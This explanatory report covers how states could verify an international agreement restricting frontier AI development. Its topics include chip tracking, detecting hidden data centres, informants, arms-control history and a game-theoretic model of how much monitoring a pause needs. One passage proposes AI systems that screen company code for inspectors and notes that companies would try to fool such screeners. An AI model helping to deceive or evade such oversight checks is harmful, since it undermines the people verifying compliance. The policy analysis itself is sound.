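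People may be easier to check than chips. Inspectors could interview engineers, and a treaty could reward staff who report violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It suggests offering asylum to an informant's family as well. These methods need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a breach and how loyal or frightened those people are.

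| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Declared chips stay in place | Possible now, with access |
| Location reports from chips | Rough position of each chip | Needs more secure chips |
| Running logged jobs again | The log is accurate | Needs research and a shared data centre |
| Network and power monitors | Chips did only the logged work | Needs research and new equipment |
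| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Some exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Interviews and informants | Any breach that staff know about | Possible now, with uncertain results |
| Spying and satellites | Undeclared sites and projects | In use, but weak against small sites |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually combine several largely independent checks, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Until research makes substantial progress, they expect that determined states could get around the technical checks. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore rely mainly on chip counts, interviews and spying.

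### Finding hidden data centres

Size largely determines whether anyone can find a secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines sites of four sizes, measured in H100 chips or their equivalent. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A program trained to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

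The table shows what each site could train, assuming that its chips run at half capacity.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Visibility from space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | None |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Poor |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Good, unless disguised |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Good, and hard to disguise |

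A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be far easier to enforce than one of 10²⁴, because a developer cheating on the higher limit would need a large site to exceed it within a few months, while a single container could exceed the lower one. But the limit has to fall as training methods improve, so even a treaty that started at 10²⁶ would gradually become harder to enforce.

Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Sales records provide another check. Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect they could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. A state could also divide a training run among several small sites, so Scher and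 Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on searching for buildings. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for those sold before the treaty began.

### Research and internal use

Algorithmic improvements are the hardest advances to detect. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

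The need for chips and skilled people still limits secret research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview those most likely to take part. Inspectors could work permanently inside the main companies, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher guesses that if research became a crime, effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative.

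AI systems that do research themselves would weaken these checks. A secret project would need fewer people who might expose it, and it could copy its AI researchers onto new machines. But a government could monitor an AI system's work far more closely than it could ethically monitor a person's. Scher proposes having AI systems screen a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it appears to break the rules, though the company would have a strong incentive to fool those systems.

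Internal deployment is also difficult to check, because the same model on the same chips could be answering customers' questions or designing its successor, and a chip count or power meter might not show the difference. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the model's parameters so that they cannot leave one data centre, then monitoring everything there. That requires much deeper access than counting chips does, including access to the work that a developer or an army would most want to keep secret.

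### When inspection is itself a threat

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but that states refuse because inspectors would also learn things that could help an enemy. Governments often say they cannot limit weapons because the other side would cheat, which is an incomplete explanation in their view.

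An agreement is therefore possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If deterrence requires a 60% chance of detection, and a state considers any monitoring that gives more than a 40% chance too revealing, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

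Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The security service that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States supported attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

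Great powers had a similar problem between the world wars. They could limit battleships because a large ship took years to build and spies could easily see it under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how poorly supplied its forces were.

The conflict between checking for breaches and protecting secrets could be severe for AI. A data centre may serve both companies and armed forces, and an inspector who can check a training run may also learn how to copy it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. If China kept foreign inspectors out of a laboratory, it might be hiding a banned training run or only protecting its methods from American spies.

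Other papers are more hopeful. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are. It argues that, with enough preparation, secrecy around AI chips would be no worse a problem than the one nuclear negotiators managed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as an assurance game, in which each state would rather hold back if its rival does. If that is right, monitoring mainly has to reassure states that already want to comply.

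Coe and Vaynman suggest using an independent inspector who would report only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and free of spies, which would be hard after the inspections in Iraq. Better remote sensing avoids this problem. Satellites made it possible to verify the first agreement on strategic missiles in 1972, and they can also monitor very large data centres, but not a laboratory's research.

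### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can sometimes redesign inspections until both accept them. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites alone could not verify the ban.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either. In the second round, the Americans proposed continuous access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments knew that this might miss some violations but accepted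 the risk, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

Politics mattered as well as engineering. Soviet leaders had decided that their generals' objections to inspection came more from bureaucracy and incompetence than from real military danger. Vaynman argues in a later book that political change inside a country can make such agreements possible, because rivals who expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

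An AI equivalent of the INF treaty sensor would show, without copying the model, whether a data centre has run a large training job. The slow connections between groups of chips come close to this. But the INF sensor only had to recognise a large physical object, whereas an algorithm has no fixed size and can be sent out of the building over any ordinary network.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency measures of New START, the main remaining nuclear treaty, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Inspections can stop when relations worsen, which is when other states most need the information.

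### How much detection is enough?

Monitoring doesn't have to catch every violation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much monitoring would be enough for a 36-month pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. The model is meant to test agreements such as Plan A, the proposed pause by the United States and China.

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for full strategic control. The two share control equally unless one breaks out, meaning that it secretly advances and its rival does not respond in time. Active development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each country's payoff is then:

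- Both cooperate: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- It breaks out: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- It waits while the other breaks out: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breach in time can restart its own development, and it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheating country then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *q* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. Cooperation is worth 2.5, so a country has no reason to cheat if *q* is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

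#### Why the window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is twice its six-month lag because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. A 32% chance of discovery within those 12 months is therefore enough at first.

But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but the time needed to close it falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two.

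A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. If inspectors uncover a secret project at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they do so within *w* months is

1 − e^(−*mw*)

For the chance of catching a breach in time to reach 32%, *mw* must be about 0.383, where *m* is the monthly monitoring rate and *w* is the window in months. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country would accept a monitoring rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.056, using unrounded figures), which Gan calls the critical window.

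| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than either country gains from the pause.

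#### What would give an agreement more time

Countries could also commit to equal safety research during the pause. In Gan's example, this lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperating to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. By then, too little of the pause remains for a country that cheated to catch up.

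| Change | Shortest workable catch-up time (months) | Last month of supportable cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Equal safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never supportable |

Growing computing power shortens the window, so limits on new chips would also help. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the trailing country's research capacity raises its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. With no growth, the catch-up time would not shrink during the pause. If computing power instead doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

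The dates also depend on how much slower the follower's research is. In Gan's model, the follower does its own research at 13% of the leader's speed. Epoch AI estimates that China has about a seventh of American computing power. If China used its chips equally well, the model would put it at about 37% of the leader's speed. With the six-month lag unchanged, the last supportable date would then move earlier, to between month 2.5 and month 8. If the two countries had equal computing power, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin unless monitoring became much cheaper.

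#### How far to trust the dates

Gan assumed the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says there is no evidence to guide what values to assign to survival and control. Month 18.9 is therefore an example of how an agreement could run out of time, not a forecast. The more robust point is that as long as a secret project can use growing computing power, a detection standard that is fast enough at first will eventually be too slow.

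Racing also remains an equilibrium. If each country expects the other to cheat, each gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so both race even with monitoring. A 32% chance of discovery only makes cheating unprofitable on average, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 50% at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 1.56, slightly more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. This agreement would not give a government strong protection against a reckless rival.

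The threat to restart can also fail. In Gan's simulation of AI development, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the payoffs above. At that risk, a country that discovered a breach would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, and its rival would know this. Safety research makes the threat believable only after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4.

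Some of the model's simplifications make it too pessimistic. It leaves out the possibility that countries would have more reason to keep an agreement they expected to renew many times. It also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive, although in Gan's simulation the leader could restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level first. Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It has no false alarms, and its monitoring cost covers resources but not the secrets inspectors might learn, which are Coe and Vaynman's concern. If those secrets were worth as much as the resources, the total cost would double and the agreement could never begin.

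### Who could respond to a great power?

Discovering a breach is only the first step. Gan cites an American assessment of nuclear verification that distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a breach mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. All three have to fit inside the response window. Suppose a secret project starts a year into the pause, when the window is 8.6 months. If inspectors find it after ten months, they have met a one-year detection standard, but the cheat has already overtaken its rival.

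No international body could force the United States or China to stop. Both can veto action by the UN Security Council, and the draft superintelligence treaty would also give each a veto on the treaty's own council. Inspectors could ask for a declared data centre to be switched off, but the host government controls the building and the police. The response to a breach would therefore come mainly from the other great power, perhaps with help from its allies.

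Governments have responded slowly to past breaches. In 1983 American satellites discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that breached the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Moscow did not agree to dismantle it until 1989, after Washington had made this a condition of a new treaty on strategic weapons. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. A response twenty times faster than the one to Krasnoyarsk would still take almost four months.

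The response an injured state controls most directly is restarting its own development. It would have to keep its data centres and research teams ready, since a two-month delay shortens an agreement's life by eight months in Gan's model. But this readiness would also make it easier for the state to cheat.

Economic pressure would be weaker. A chip embargo would not remove chips already in a secret Chinese data centre, and it would hardly affect the United States. Sanctions might persuade a government to give up a project that needed several years, but probably not one it expected to succeed in six months.

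A state could also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. Coe and Vaynman write that states have responded to a rival's arming with sanctions, more weapons of their own, limited strikes and invasion. Any attack on a nuclear power could start a much larger war, but a state might take that risk if it believed its rival was about to become unbeatable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that better secrecy could increase this danger, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the technology has more reason to attack.

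Members could reduce these risks by agreeing on a sequence of responses in advance. A credible report of a hidden site might give inspectors the right to visit within a week. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to demand such inspections at short notice, but none has ever used it. If the accused state refused, the other state could restart development at a declared site, where the accused state's inspectors could see how far the work had gone. The state that restarted could stop again if the report proved false.
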